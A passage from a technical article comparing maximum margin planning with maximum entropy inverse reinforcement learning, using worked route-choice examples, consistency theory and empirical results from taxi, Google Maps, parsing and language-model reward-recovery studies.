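which falls as g grows. Beyond g = 1 the trips by route 1 cost nothing, and the average is (1 − p)(1 + g), which rises. The minimum is therefore at exactly g = 1 for every p strictly between one half and 1.

MaxEnt gives route 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). This equals p when g = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log of the odds.

| Share taking route 1 | Gap from the hinge loss | Gap from MaxEnt |
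| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 |
| 100% | anything from 1 up | no finite value |

The difference comes from how the two loops update the gap. In the margin loop, each trip by route 1 raises the gap by a full step until it reaches 1, and each trip by route 2 lowers it by a full step. A driver who takes route 1 on 60 per cent of trips and one who takes it on 90 per cent both raise the gap more often than they lower it, so both end at 1. In the MaxEnt loop, the size of the change depends on how unexpected the trip was. If the model gives route 1 a probability P, a trip by route 1 raises the gap by 1 − P and a trip by route 2 lowers it by P. These changes balance only when P equals the driver's actual share of trips by route 1.

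The hinge loss puts the gap at 1 because the analyst set the task loss to 1. With a task loss of 2, the gap would be 2. We can't correct this afterwards by fitting a curve that converts gaps into probabilities, because the 60 per cent driver and the 90 per cent driver have the same gap.

### One short route and nine long ones

The hinge loss puts the routes in the right order in the two-route example, but it can fail to do so when there are more routes. For example, a driver might have ten separate routes, one of length 10 and nine of length 12. The driver takes the short one 40 per cent of the time and splits the other 60 per cent equally among the long ones, about 6.7 per cent each. The reward is −c per unit of length, and the task loss is 1 for any wrong route.

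Under MaxEnt, the short route is exp(2c) times as likely as any one long route. The observed ratio is 6, so c = ln(6)/2, or about 0.90.

For the hinge loss, a trip by the short route costs 1 − 2c, since its strongest rival is a long route that scores 2c less and gets the task loss of 1 added. A trip by a long route costs 1 + 2c, because the short route is its strongest rival. For c between 0 and one half, the average is

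0.4(1 − 2c) + 0.6(1 + 2c) = 1 + 0.4c,

which is smallest at c = 0. Negative values of c are worse too. The hinge loss thus gives length no cost at all, although the driver takes the short route six times as often as any other. Every route then ties for best, so a planner using this reward might return any of them.

The long trips are spread evenly over the nine long routes, but in the hinge loss they all count together against the short route. The hinge loss therefore favours the short route only if it has more trips than the long routes combined. As the short route's share passes one half, c jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there until the share reaches 100 per cent. The MaxEnt cost rises smoothly from zero at a share of 10 per cent, where the driver takes every route equally often, to 0.41 at 20 per cent and 1.10 at 50 per cent.

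Using a different task loss changes the answer but does not make it more informative. If the loss counts the length of road that is not on the recorded route, a wrong long route has a loss of 12 and a wrong short one a loss of 10. The hinge loss then gives c = 1, which looks close to MaxEnt's 0.90. But it also gives 1 for a driver who takes all ten routes equally often and so has shown no preference. In both cases, a cost of 1 per unit only cancels the extra 2 that the task loss adds to the long routes.

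### What the penalty on the weights changes

MMP always includes the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², and with it the hinge gap does vary with p. Suppose that the two routes in the first example differ by one unit of a single feature, so that the gap g equals the weight. For g up to 1, the objective is

1 − (2p − 1)g + (λ/2)g²,

and the best gap is (2p − 1)/λ, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Share taking route 1 | λ near 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | MaxEnt, no penalty |
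| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

With λ = 0.5 the hinge gaps are close to the log odds up to a share of about 75 per cent, but only because of the feature's units. If someone measures the feature in units half as large, the routes differ by 2, and the same λ gives a gap of 1 for both the 75 per cent driver and the 60 per cent one. Testing different values of λ on held-out trips wouldn't reveal the right one either if the test is whether the planner returns the driver's usual route, because every λ in the table passes that test.

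A penalty distorts MaxEnt as well. With λ = 1, MaxEnt's gaps shrink to 0.08 for the 60 per cent driver and 0.32 for the 90 per cent driver. As trips accumulate and the analyst can weaken the penalty, MaxEnt's gaps approach 0.41 and 2.20, while the hinge gaps both approach 1. In the example with ten routes, no penalty can help the hinge loss, because its solution is already zero and a penalty only pulls towards zero.

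### When the hinge loss finds the best route

Statisticians call a loss Fisher consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, always leads to the decision with the smallest expected task loss. The hinge loss is consistent for two options but not for many, as the example with ten routes shows. The general result has been known since 2007.

Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, give a short geometric proof with three options. Suppose the options are routes and all three score the same, so that every trip has a hinge loss of 1. This tie minimises the average loss whether drivers split evenly between routes 1 and 2, routes 1 and 3, or routes 2 and 3. A rule that turns scores into a choice must name one route for the tie, and any route it names is not among the best in one of the three cases. They also show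 that replacing the hinge with a smooth curve doesn't help if the loss still compares the recorded option only with its strongest rival.

*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) shows that when all mistakes are equally bad, the hinge loss is consistent exactly when some option has a probability above one half in every situation. One of the paper's two proposed repairs is to truncate the loss. If we cap the hinge loss at 1 in the ten-route example, a trip by a long route has a loss of 1 however large c is, so these trips no longer pull c down, and any c of at least 0.5 minimises the average loss. However, the capped loss is not convex, so a learner can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

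Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) point out in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* that structured prediction problems, such as choosing a whole path, have exponentially many possible outputs, so a single output rarely has more than half the probability. A driver who passes 20 forks and takes the favourite road at each one 95 per cent of the time follows the whole favourite route on only 36 per cent of trips. If the task loss is 1 for any departure from the recorded route, minimising the hinge loss gives this very predictable driver a reward of zero everywhere.

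MMP's usual task loss handles this driver well. If the loss counts wrong turns, and each fork has two roads that rejoin, the hinge loss splits into a separate two-route problem at each fork. The driver takes the favourite road 95 per cent of the time at every fork, so that road gets a gap of 1 over the other, and the planner returns the favourite route.

Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, worked out how far such help from the task loss can go. They assume that the loss is symmetric. For the hinge loss to be consistent with more than two options, the task loss must behave like a distance, and every three options must have some option "between" them. That means an option z such that the loss between any two of the three equals the loss from one to z plus the loss from z to the other. (z can be one of the three.)

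Departure times satisfy this condition if the task loss is the number of hours by which a prediction is wrong. For example, eight o'clock lies between seven and nine. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the hinge loss is consistent for any distance measured along a tree, and a line of hours is the simplest kind of tree. The best prediction need not be the most common time. If 40 per cent of drivers leave at seven, 20 per cent at eight and 40 per cent at nine, the best prediction is eight, with an average error of 0.8 hours against 1 hour for the others.

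They also prove consistency for a case equivalent to two forks in a row, each with two roads, where the loss counts wrong turns. A single fork with three separate roads fails the condition because no route lies between the three. The theory therefore does not guarantee in general that MMP will find the best route on a real map, where several quite different routes lead to the same place. It does guarantee this if a single route has at least half the probability and the task loss is a distance.

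A loss that sums over all the rivals, instead of using only the strongest, can be consistent. Tewari and Bartlett confirm this for one that still uses the hinge. But a city has far too many routes to add up a hinge for each. MaxEnt can sum over all routes because the exponential of a path's reward is a product of terms, one for each stretch of road, and a hinge doesn't factor in this way.

### Sparse solutions

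Because the hinge loss is flat once a trip beats its margin, such a trip has no effect on the solution, which often depends on only a few of the training examples. This property, called sparseness, is most useful for kernel classifiers, which label a new example by comparing it with stored training examples and so need less computation when fewer are stored.

*Sparseness Versus Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2004) proves that, for a family of convex losses, sparseness does not occur when the loss allows conditional probabilities to be estimated unambiguously. It also derives the exact trade-off between sparseness and probability estimation.

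In the two-route example, suppose 90 of 100 trips are by route 1 and 10 by route 2. The hinge gap is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if we deleted 79 of the route 1 trips, because route 1 would still lead by 11 trips to 10. The same deletion would cut the MaxEnt gap from 2.20 to 0.10. The hinge gap therefore cannot measure how much more common route 1 was.

### A planner needs only the best path

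Defenders of margin methods can answer that none of this matters for a robot, which only has to drive one path and never has to output a probability. The planner returns the same route for the 60 per cent driver and the 90 per cent driver because both prefer it.

Statistical theory partly supports this reply. Nowak-Vila and colleagues' 2020 paper contrasts methods that estimate probabilities and then decide with methods, such as the support vector machine, that estimate the decision directly. A method that estimates probabilities has to learn all of their variation, which can be complicated even far from the point where the decision changes. For two options, the standard bound on the excess error shrinks as 1/√n for the hinge loss, where n is the number of examples, and as 1/n^(1/4) for the logistic loss, which is MaxEnt with two options. Halving the bound therefore takes 4 times as much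 data with the hinge loss and 16 times as much with the logistic loss.

These are general bounds for flexible models, and the logistic one improves when few situations are close calls. MaxEnt-type methods also learn quickly when the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the weights, measured by how much it affects the fit, shrinks as 1/n up to logarithmic factors, so the error itself shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The result holds even if the drivers don't choose in the way the model assumes, in which case the weights approach those of the closest model. So it isn't clear that the hinge loss needs less data than MaxEnt on the kind of problem MMP solves with linear rewards.

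The reply is sound when a majority or a suitable task loss ensures that the hinge loss picks the right path, and no one needs anything beyond the path. The ten-route example shows what happens when the first condition fails. The second fails in several ordinary situations.

Forecasting a driver's path requires probabilities, which MMP does not provide. Ziebart and colleagues call it "incapable of density estimation". Guessing a destination from the start of a trip also requires probabilities. Suppose drivers bound for the office take the bridge 90 per cent of the time, drivers bound for the airport take it 60 per cent of the time, and both destinations are equally common. The probability that a car on the bridge is going to the office is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If the features let the hinge loss fit each case separately, it gives the bridge a gap of 1 for both destinations,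 so seeing the car there does not help us guess where it is going.

A planner may need the size of a reward gap when it has to weigh that gap against something else. For example, two people share a car. On solo trips, one takes the coast road 60 per cent of the time and the other takes the motorway 90 per cent of the time. A planner that adds up their hinge rewards finds a tie, because the gap is 1 in each direction. With MaxEnt rewards, the motorway wins by 2.20 to 0.41. This sum assumes that both people choose equally noisily, so a steadier choice means a stronger preference. If the second person is just more consistent, the sum overstates how much they care. Hinge rewards don't avoid that assumption, and they treat every majority preference as equally strong, which is harder to defend.

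### Between the hinge and MaxEnt

One formula contains both losses. For a demonstration d, it is

(1/β) log Σ exp(β[w·f(z) + loss(z)]) − w·f(d),

where the sum runs over all paths z. As β grows, the largest term dominates the sum, and the formula becomes the structured hinge loss. With N paths, the difference between the two is at most (log N)/β. With β = 1 and a task loss of zero, the formula is log Z − w·f(d), which is minus the log of the demonstration's probability under MaxEnt.

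Setting β = 1 and keeping the task loss gives the softmax-margin loss, which Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, developed for labelling text. Here is what several settings give for the two examples, with a task loss of 1 wherever it is not zero:

| Setting | Gap, 60% driver | Gap, 90% driver | Cost per unit, ten routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1, no task loss (MaxEnt) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
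| β = 1 (softmax-margin) | 0.73 | 3.10 | 1.06 |
| β = 10 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| β = 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited β (hinge) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The information about how often the driver takes each route disappears because the task loss stays at 1 while the noise shrinks, until the gap is nearly all margin. A large β alone does not destroy this information. Without a task loss, changing β only changes the units of the reward, so at β = 10 the MaxEnt gaps would be 0.04 and 0.22, a tenth of the original gaps.

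Softmax-margin training is mostly the same as MaxEnt training, except that the learner adds the task loss to each stretch of road before running the two passes that compute the partition function Z, much as MMP adds it before planning. Gimpel and Smith show that the softmax-margin loss is convex and is an upper bound on the hinge loss, the MaxEnt loss and the expected task loss under the model. They count its probabilistic interpretation as an advantage over max-margin training.

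In the two-route example, applying the ordinary formula 1/(1 + exp(−g)) to the softmax-margin gaps gives 68 per cent for the driver whose true share is 60 per cent, and 96 per cent for the driver whose true share is 90 per cent. These probabilities are too high because training adds a margin to the gaps and the formula doesn't remove it. The model still ranks the drivers correctly, which the hinge loss fails to do, but a user who needs accurate probabilities should train without the task loss.

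Gimpel and Smith tested softmax-margin on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They measured F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Softmax-margin scored 85.84, compared with 85.46 for ordinary likelihood training, the counterpart of MaxEnt, and 85.28 for max-margin training. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the test evaluated only each model's highest-scoring labelling of a sentence, not its probabilities.

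When actions have random outcomes, the sum over paths is the wrong quantity, for the reasons that led to maximum causal entropy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead studies the soft-optimal value, the largest achievable sum of expected reward and a bonus for randomness in the driver's choices. The loss is that value minus the reward of the recorded trip. If the bonus shrinks to zero, the loss becomes the best achievable expected reward minus the recorded reward, which is MMP's loss without the task loss.

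With unlimited data, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the driver's choices. On a finite record the two can differ by chance, for example if the bridge was clear on more of the recorded mornings than usual. The soft-value loss is still convex on a finite record, but the likelihood in general is not. When the model can match the driver exactly, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the driver's distribution over trips to the model's, so this excess, unlike that of the hinge loss, measures how wrong the forecasts are.

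### Learning as a game against an adversary

Softmax-margin blends the two losses. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) instead keeps the task loss and changes what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang) describes and extends this approach.

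The learning problem is a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, to try to minimise the task loss. An adversary takes the demonstrator's role and tries to maximise that loss, but its average feature counts must match those in the demonstrations. The learner therefore prepares for the worst demonstrator that the feature counts allow, without assuming that the recorded behaviour was close to optimal.

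In the ten-route example, the average recorded length is 11.2, so the adversary must take the short route on 40 per cent of trips. It can divide the other 60 per cent among the long routes as it likes. The learner's best reply is to take the short route every time, which is wrong on 60 per cent of trips. The learner does worse if it moves any probability to the long routes, because the adversary can avoid whichever of them the learner favours. So the game gives the right route, whereas the hinge loss gave a ten-way tie.

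As in MaxEnt, the learned reward comes from the weights that enforce the match with the feature counts. Here the reward falls by 0.5 per unit of length, so the short route's reward is 2 × 0.5 = 1 higher than the others'. That gap is the same for any share of the short route between 10 and 100 per cent. The adversarial method therefore corrects the decision but, with this task loss, still doesn't show how much better the short route is. The adversary's mixture doesn't provide a forecast either, because any division in which no long route gets more than 40 per cent is equally good for the adversary.

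Using log loss as the payoff recovers the frequencies. The game becomes the betting argument for MaxEnt, and Bashiri and colleagues prove that its solution is the MaxEnt distribution. The cost per unit is then 0.90. MaxEnt is one member of a family of worst-case methods, each of which maximises a generalised form of entropy that depends on its payoff. The payoff determines whether the learned reward is suited to choosing routes, as with a loss for wrong routes, or to estimating probabilities, as with log loss.

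In 2020, Nowak-Vila and colleagues arrived at the same kind of game while looking for a loss that extends the hinge from two options to many. Their max-min loss is always consistent, but with only two options its shape differs slightly from the ordinary hinge, so in 2021 they also proposed a compromise. Like the hinge, this loss uses the strongest rival to the recorded option, but it considers only probability mixtures under which the recorded option would have been the best guess. It is consistent whenever all mistakes are equally bad, though it is inconsistent for some other task losses.

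Games are harder to solve than planning problems. Chen and colleagues used the double oracle procedure, which starts with a few policies for each player, solves that small game, adds each player's best reply to the other's current mixture, and repeats until neither player has a better reply to add. In the worst case, this could need exponentially many policies, and a world with only ten states, two actions and five time steps already has 2^50 deterministic ones, about a million billion. Bashiri and colleagues instead describe each player by the probability of each action in each state at each time step, which takes 100 numbers in that world. For losses that add up over states and actions, the game then becomes a convex problem of manageable size.

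## Which family predicts real behaviour better?

Two large studies of recorded driving, from 2008 and 2023, compared maximum margin planning (MMP) with maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt). MaxEnt predicted drivers' routes better in both, by about one to six percentage points. Results for other kinds of behaviour were less clear. The two families tied at parsing sentences, and each did better on some measures in tests on small language models.

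### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues ran their comparison in the 2008 paper that introduced MaxEnt. They recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and divided the record into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too full of loops or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them. The researchers measured how much of the real route's distance the prediction matched, and how often it matched at least 90 per cent.

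| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, highest-reward path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Bayesian IRL uses the action-based model. MaxEnt beat every other method on every measure, and every lead was significant at the 1 per cent level. MMP has no log probability because it doesn't assign probabilities to routes.

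The two log probabilities differ by 1.06. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt typically assigned the driver's route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. Some of that lead may come from restricting MaxEnt to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which left it fewer paths to spread its probability over.

The route-matching scores are a fairer test for MMP. MaxEnt's most likely path is the path with the highest reward, so a planner can use MaxEnt's weights in the same way as MMP's. With MMP's weights, the planner's path matched at least 90 per cent of the demonstrated route on 46.56 per cent of trips, compared with 50.75 per cent for the action-based weights and 52.98 per cent for MaxEnt's. On these trips MMP was therefore worse even at finding the best path, which defenders of margin methods argue is all a planner needs. Its improvement over the fastest route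 was only about a third of MaxEnt's.

The paper doesn't give the task loss or the penalty used for MMP, so readers can't judge how well the team tuned it. But J. Andrew Bagnell co-invented both methods, which makes a careless version of MMP less likely.

Better features helped more than the change of method. A 2009 paper by Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day and the locations of accidents, construction and congestion to the MaxEnt model. The new model matched at least 90 per cent of the route on 61.0 per cent of trips, eight points more than the 2008 model. The test trips must have differed a little, since the fastest route's score also rose, from 43.1 to 44.0 per cent. The paper gives no result for MMP with the new features.

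The same paper also tested guessing a driver's destination partway through a trip, which MMP can't do. The MaxEnt model's guesses were much closer than those of a model that predicts one turn at a time. They were also somewhat better than those of Predestination, an earlier system built for this task, when 10 to 30 per cent or about 90 per cent of the trip was complete.

### Trips in Google Maps

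*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* repeated the comparison in 2023 with far more data. The team used two weeks of trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on, split by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. An average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. Many of these drivers may have been following the app's directions, so the records probably mix their own preferences with Google's recommendations.

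Training on the whole world took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, so the team compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, using 360,000 test trips. It tested each method with four kinds of reward: a weighted sum of road features, a neural network, a separate parameter for every road segment, and the network plus the separate parameters. In the worldwide versions, the weighted sum has about 3,900 weights, the network has 144,000, and there are 360 million separate parameters. Training started from a hand-tuned reward that combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

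The main score was the share of trips on which the highest-reward path matched the driver's route exactly. For cars, the results were:

| Reward model | MMP | Bayesian IRL | MaxEnt | Receding horizon | MaxEnt's log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 42.44% | 45.24% | 45.21% | 45.52% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 42.41% | 46.17% | 45.44% | 46.26% | 3.73 |
| One parameter per road | 48.53% | 49.00% | 49.22% | 49.26% | 26.75 |
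| Network plus one per road | 46.82% | 49.88% | 50.07% | 50.30% | 2.89 |

The fastest route exactly matched the route taken on 40.34 per cent of trips, and the best route under the hand-tuned reward did so on 42.74 per cent. Bayesian IRL here means searching for the single most probable reward under the action-based model, rather than computing a full posterior. The team that ran the comparison also developed the receding-horizon method.

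MMP came last with every reward model. MaxEnt's lead over it ranged from 0.7 to 3.3 points, and with 360,000 trips the standard error of such a difference is about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain it. With a weighted sum, MMP ended up slightly below the hand-tuned reward that its training started from, and the share of road segments that its routes had in common with the drivers' fell from 68.2 to 65.3 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, MMP improved on the hand-tuned reward but still came last among the learned rewards.

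MaxEnt did not clearly beat the action-based model this time. Bayesian IRL was ahead with the neural network and, on two-wheelers, also with the combined reward, by 55.46 to 54.90 per cent. The label bias that Ziebart and colleagues criticised in the action-based model seems to have done little harm to its predictions on these roads.

The choice of reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from the weighted sum to one parameter per road raised MMP's score by 6.1 points, while switching from MMP to MaxEnt with the weighted sum raised it by 2.8. MMP with one parameter per road also beat MaxEnt with a neural network. Having a parameter for each road makes it possible to correct map errors on individual roads. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned reward corrected this with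 a large positive value for that one stretch. Correcting it through the weight on a general feature, such as road type, would have changed the reward for every similar road.

A drawback of the extra parameters is that a correction for one road in Nottingham doesn't help on any other road. Adding the neural network to these parameters raised MaxEnt's score by 0.9 points but lowered MMP's by 1.7, and the study doesn't explain why.

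### Good routes with bad probabilities

MaxEnt matched the driver's route more often with one parameter per road than with the neural network alone, but its log loss was about seven times as high, at 26.75. This means that the model typically gave the driver's actual route a probability of about one in 400 billion, compared with about one in 18 for the combined reward.

Exact matching depends only on which route has the highest reward, whereas log loss also depends on how far apart the routes' rewards are. For the commuter who misses the exit one day in four, MaxEnt with weights of −1 per minute and −2 per left turn gives the missed exit a probability of about five in a million, and the average log loss over the trips is 3.1. Doubling both weights raises the loss to 6.0, while the fitted weights, about −0.10 and −0.17, lower it to 1.3. A planner takes the ring road under all three sets of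 weights, so exact matching would score them equally.

Something similar probably happened in Google's study. The model with one parameter per road starts from the hand-tuned reward and can only correct individual roads, so it can't easily shrink the whole reward when drivers are inconsistent. The weighted sum and the neural network can do this by changing a few weights. A probabilistic training method therefore doesn't guarantee useful probabilities, and anyone who needs them should check the log loss as well as the routes.

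Google's application needs only the routes. The learned rewards go into a database, and a fast graph search then finds the best path for each request. The global model, which uses the receding-horizon method with the combined reward, matched 49.58 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.83 per cent for the hand-tuned reward. This is the 16 per cent relative improvement in the study's headline, which also gives 24 per cent for two-wheelers. The noise model was useful here because it produced better weights for an ordinary planner, even though the finished product does not use the probabilities.

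### One number between MMP and MaxEnt

Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), the method in the fifth column of the table, has a setting H that moves it between the classic methods. Its simulated driver weighs up many routes for the first H steps and then follows the single best path to the destination. Each round of learning goes as follows:

1. An ordinary shortest-path search finds the best total reward from every junction to the destination.
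2. Starting from those values, the learner runs H rounds of MaxEnt's backward pass, which combines the roads out of each junction with a log-sum instead of taking the best one.
3. The simulated driver picks roads at random with the resulting probabilities for H steps, and then follows the best path.
4. At every junction on the recorded route, the learner compares the road the real driver took with the roads the simulated driver would take. It then adjusts the reward to make the real driver's road more likely.

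With H = 0, the simulated driver takes the best path, which gives MMP if the task loss is already part of the reward. With H = 1, it makes one noisy choice at each junction and assumes it will follow the best path afterwards, which is the action-based model of Bayesian IRL. With unlimited H, the method becomes MaxEnt.

In the small network with three equally good routes, H = 0 leaves a tie, and the planner returns one of the routes. H = 1 gives the action-based forecast of 50 per cent for route 3 and 25 per cent for each of the others. H = 2 is enough to give MaxEnt's even split, because the backward pass then reaches the fork and counts both branches.

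On the Google data, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than MaxEnt. The team hypothesises that people consider all the options over the next stretch of a journey and use a rough approximation beyond it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, so neither lead meets the usual 5 per cent standard. RHIP also had an extra setting to tune, which helps when results are this close. The saving in training time is much better established.

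MaxEnt was also the hardest method to train. Its loss spiked when rewards came close to zero, and the team proved that these spikes occur when loops make the sum over all paths grow without limit. In the earlier example of a junction with three blocks to drive round, the sum is finite only if each block has a reward below about −1.10 (minus the logarithm of 3). For a whole road network, it depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that contains the exponential of each road's reward, leaving out the destination. The loss is finite when this eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1.

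Careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules controlled the problem. MMP, Bayesian IRL and RHIP with a finite H don't have it, because they don't sum over endless loops. The team also sped up MaxEnt by 16 per cent, without losing accuracy, by starting its backward pass from the values of the best paths, as RHIP does.

### A simulated highway

Driving records don't include the true reward, so neither study could check the learned weights directly. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun used simulations, where they could compare learned rewards with the true one. Their method, GPIRL, combines MaxEnt's model of a noisy demonstrator with a reward that can be almost any smooth function of the features. They compared it with MaxEnt, with five margin-type methods including MMP and LEARCH, and with FIRL, which builds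 its own features but assumes an optimal demonstrator.

The score was the reward a planner loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Levine and colleagues had the planner act without noise in this test, because scoring noisy behaviour would have been unfair to margin methods. They also tested each learned reward in four new random environments, where a reward based on the wrong features should do badly.

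GPIRL, MaxEnt and FIRL consistently beat the five margin-type methods. On a grid of coloured objects, GPIRL needed only 16 short demonstrations to learn a reward that worked as well as the true one. MaxEnt did worse because the true reward depended on being near two colours at once, which its weighted sum couldn't express. FIRL was flexible enough but had no model of mistakes, so it learned an overly complicated reward under which the noisy demonstrator would have been optimal.

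The grid experiments favoured the probabilistic methods because the demonstrations came from MaxEnt's own noise model. A highway simulator gave a better test because people also provided demonstrations there. Drivers were meant to go as fast as possible while staying below twice the speed of traffic near police vehicles. GPIRL again came closest to the true reward, and Levine and colleagues list it as one of the three best methods, along with FIRL and a version of MaxEnt that favours few features. They deliberately chose problems that are hard for weighted sums, and expected MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known. The experiments show that a noise model and a flexible reward each help, but a learner with only one of them can still go wrong.

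### Parsing sentences

Results were much closer on a task unrelated to driving. *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) treats the grammatical analysis of a sentence as a planning problem. A parser builds a tree of phrases one grammar rule at a time, much as a driver builds a route one road at a time. Each rule has a weight, and the reward of a tree is the sum of its rules' weights. The demonstrations are trees that human annotators drew for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The paper compares five IRL methods and the perceptron on sentences of up to 15 words, with 3,392 weights to learn. The experiments took about 30,000 hours of computing.

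In ten-fold cross-validation, margin training had an average F1 of 88.45, MaxEnt 88.28 and policy matching 88.26. Policy matching fits the action-based model by making its choice probabilities agree with the annotators' choices. These three methods did not differ significantly, but all did significantly better than the perceptron, at 87.86. A hundred passes over the training data took about 8 hours for the margin method and 13 for MaxEnt, even though MaxEnt summed over only the 50 best trees for each sentence.

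On the single test set that parsing researchers normally used, MaxEnt found the exact tree for 55.7 per cent of sentences and margin training for 52.9 per cent, with penalties tuned for each method. Policy matching appeared to reduce errors by 26 per cent from a standard baseline, against 21 per cent for MaxEnt. Neither gap held up across the ten splits. The taxi study used only one split of trips from 25 drivers, so its gaps could also come from a lucky split, though they were larger. Google's gaps are less likely to, because the test set was so large and the methods ranked in the same order for cars and two-wheelers.

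The tie is probably due to the kind of behaviour. Most short sentences have one correct tree, and trained annotators usually find it, so a single answer tends to have most of the probability. When it does, and all mistakes count equally, the hinge loss is sure to pick the right answer. Drivers making the same trip, by contrast, often split among several routes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a similar rule of thumb, that margin methods are very effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

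### Language models

More recently, researchers have used IRL to study what reward a language model has learned in training. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the whole process of training language models to follow human wishes from an IRL perspective. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) addressed the narrower task of recovering a trained model's reward from its output. It used a margin method, partly because margin methods can work with a finite set of examples. That advantage matters little when each example offers only two options, because MaxEnt then only has to sum two terms.

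In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) compared the two families on a case where they knew the true reward. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward using only 20,000 pairs of texts. Each pair contained responses to the same prompt from the model before and after this training, and the learner treated the trained model's response as preferred. The margin method required the preferred text to score at least 0.8 higher. For MaxEnt, the loss was the negative log probability of choosing the preferred text over the other.

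The table gives three measures for a model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUC show how well the recovered reward separates preferred text from the rest. AUC is the chance that the reward scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that is not preferred. The STARC distance measures how far the recovered scores are from the true ones after adjusting for scale and offset, so lower is better.

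| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| MaxEnt | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| MaxEnt, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| MaxEnt, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

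In the first two rows, MaxEnt has the better F1, while the margin method has the better AUC and comes closer to the true reward. The gaps are small, which is about what theory predicts, since each example has only two options and the hinge loss reliably finds the better of two.

The other rows come from Patel and colleagues' proposal, which gives extra weight to pairs that the learner gets wrong or scores almost equally. MaxEnt leads on all three measures in both versions of this method, sometimes by very little. The version that finds these pairs without labels is the best at separating the texts but the worst at recovering the true reward, although Patel and colleagues write in the text that it has the lowest STARC distance. As with Google's routes, good predictions did not guarantee that the size of the rewards was right.

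The pairs also contain noise that neither method models. The learner treats the later model's text as preferred even when it is more toxic. Patel and colleagues note that their data cover only toxicity removal and that they have not yet tried much larger models.

The paper does test whether a recovered reward is good enough to train on. After training a fresh copy of a model with 360 million parameters, about 6 per cent of its output was toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9 per cent with a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent with the original classifier. The paper does not give separate results for margin and MaxEnt rewards in this test, so we can't tell which is better to train on.

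## Are real demonstrators noisily rational?

Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) predicted drivers' routes better than maximum margin planning (MMP), and it can learn how much better one route is than another. The second advantage, and probably the first, depends on noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. With the reliability parameter beta written out, the assumption is

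P(z) = exp(βw·f(z)) / Σ exp(βw·f(z)).

At β = 0 the driver picks routes at random, and as β grows the driver settles on the best one. The formula assumes that every path is a separate option, that every trip is an independent draw, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward the driver loses by making it. People violate all of these assumptions, and some violations are more harmful than others.

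### What beta can absorb

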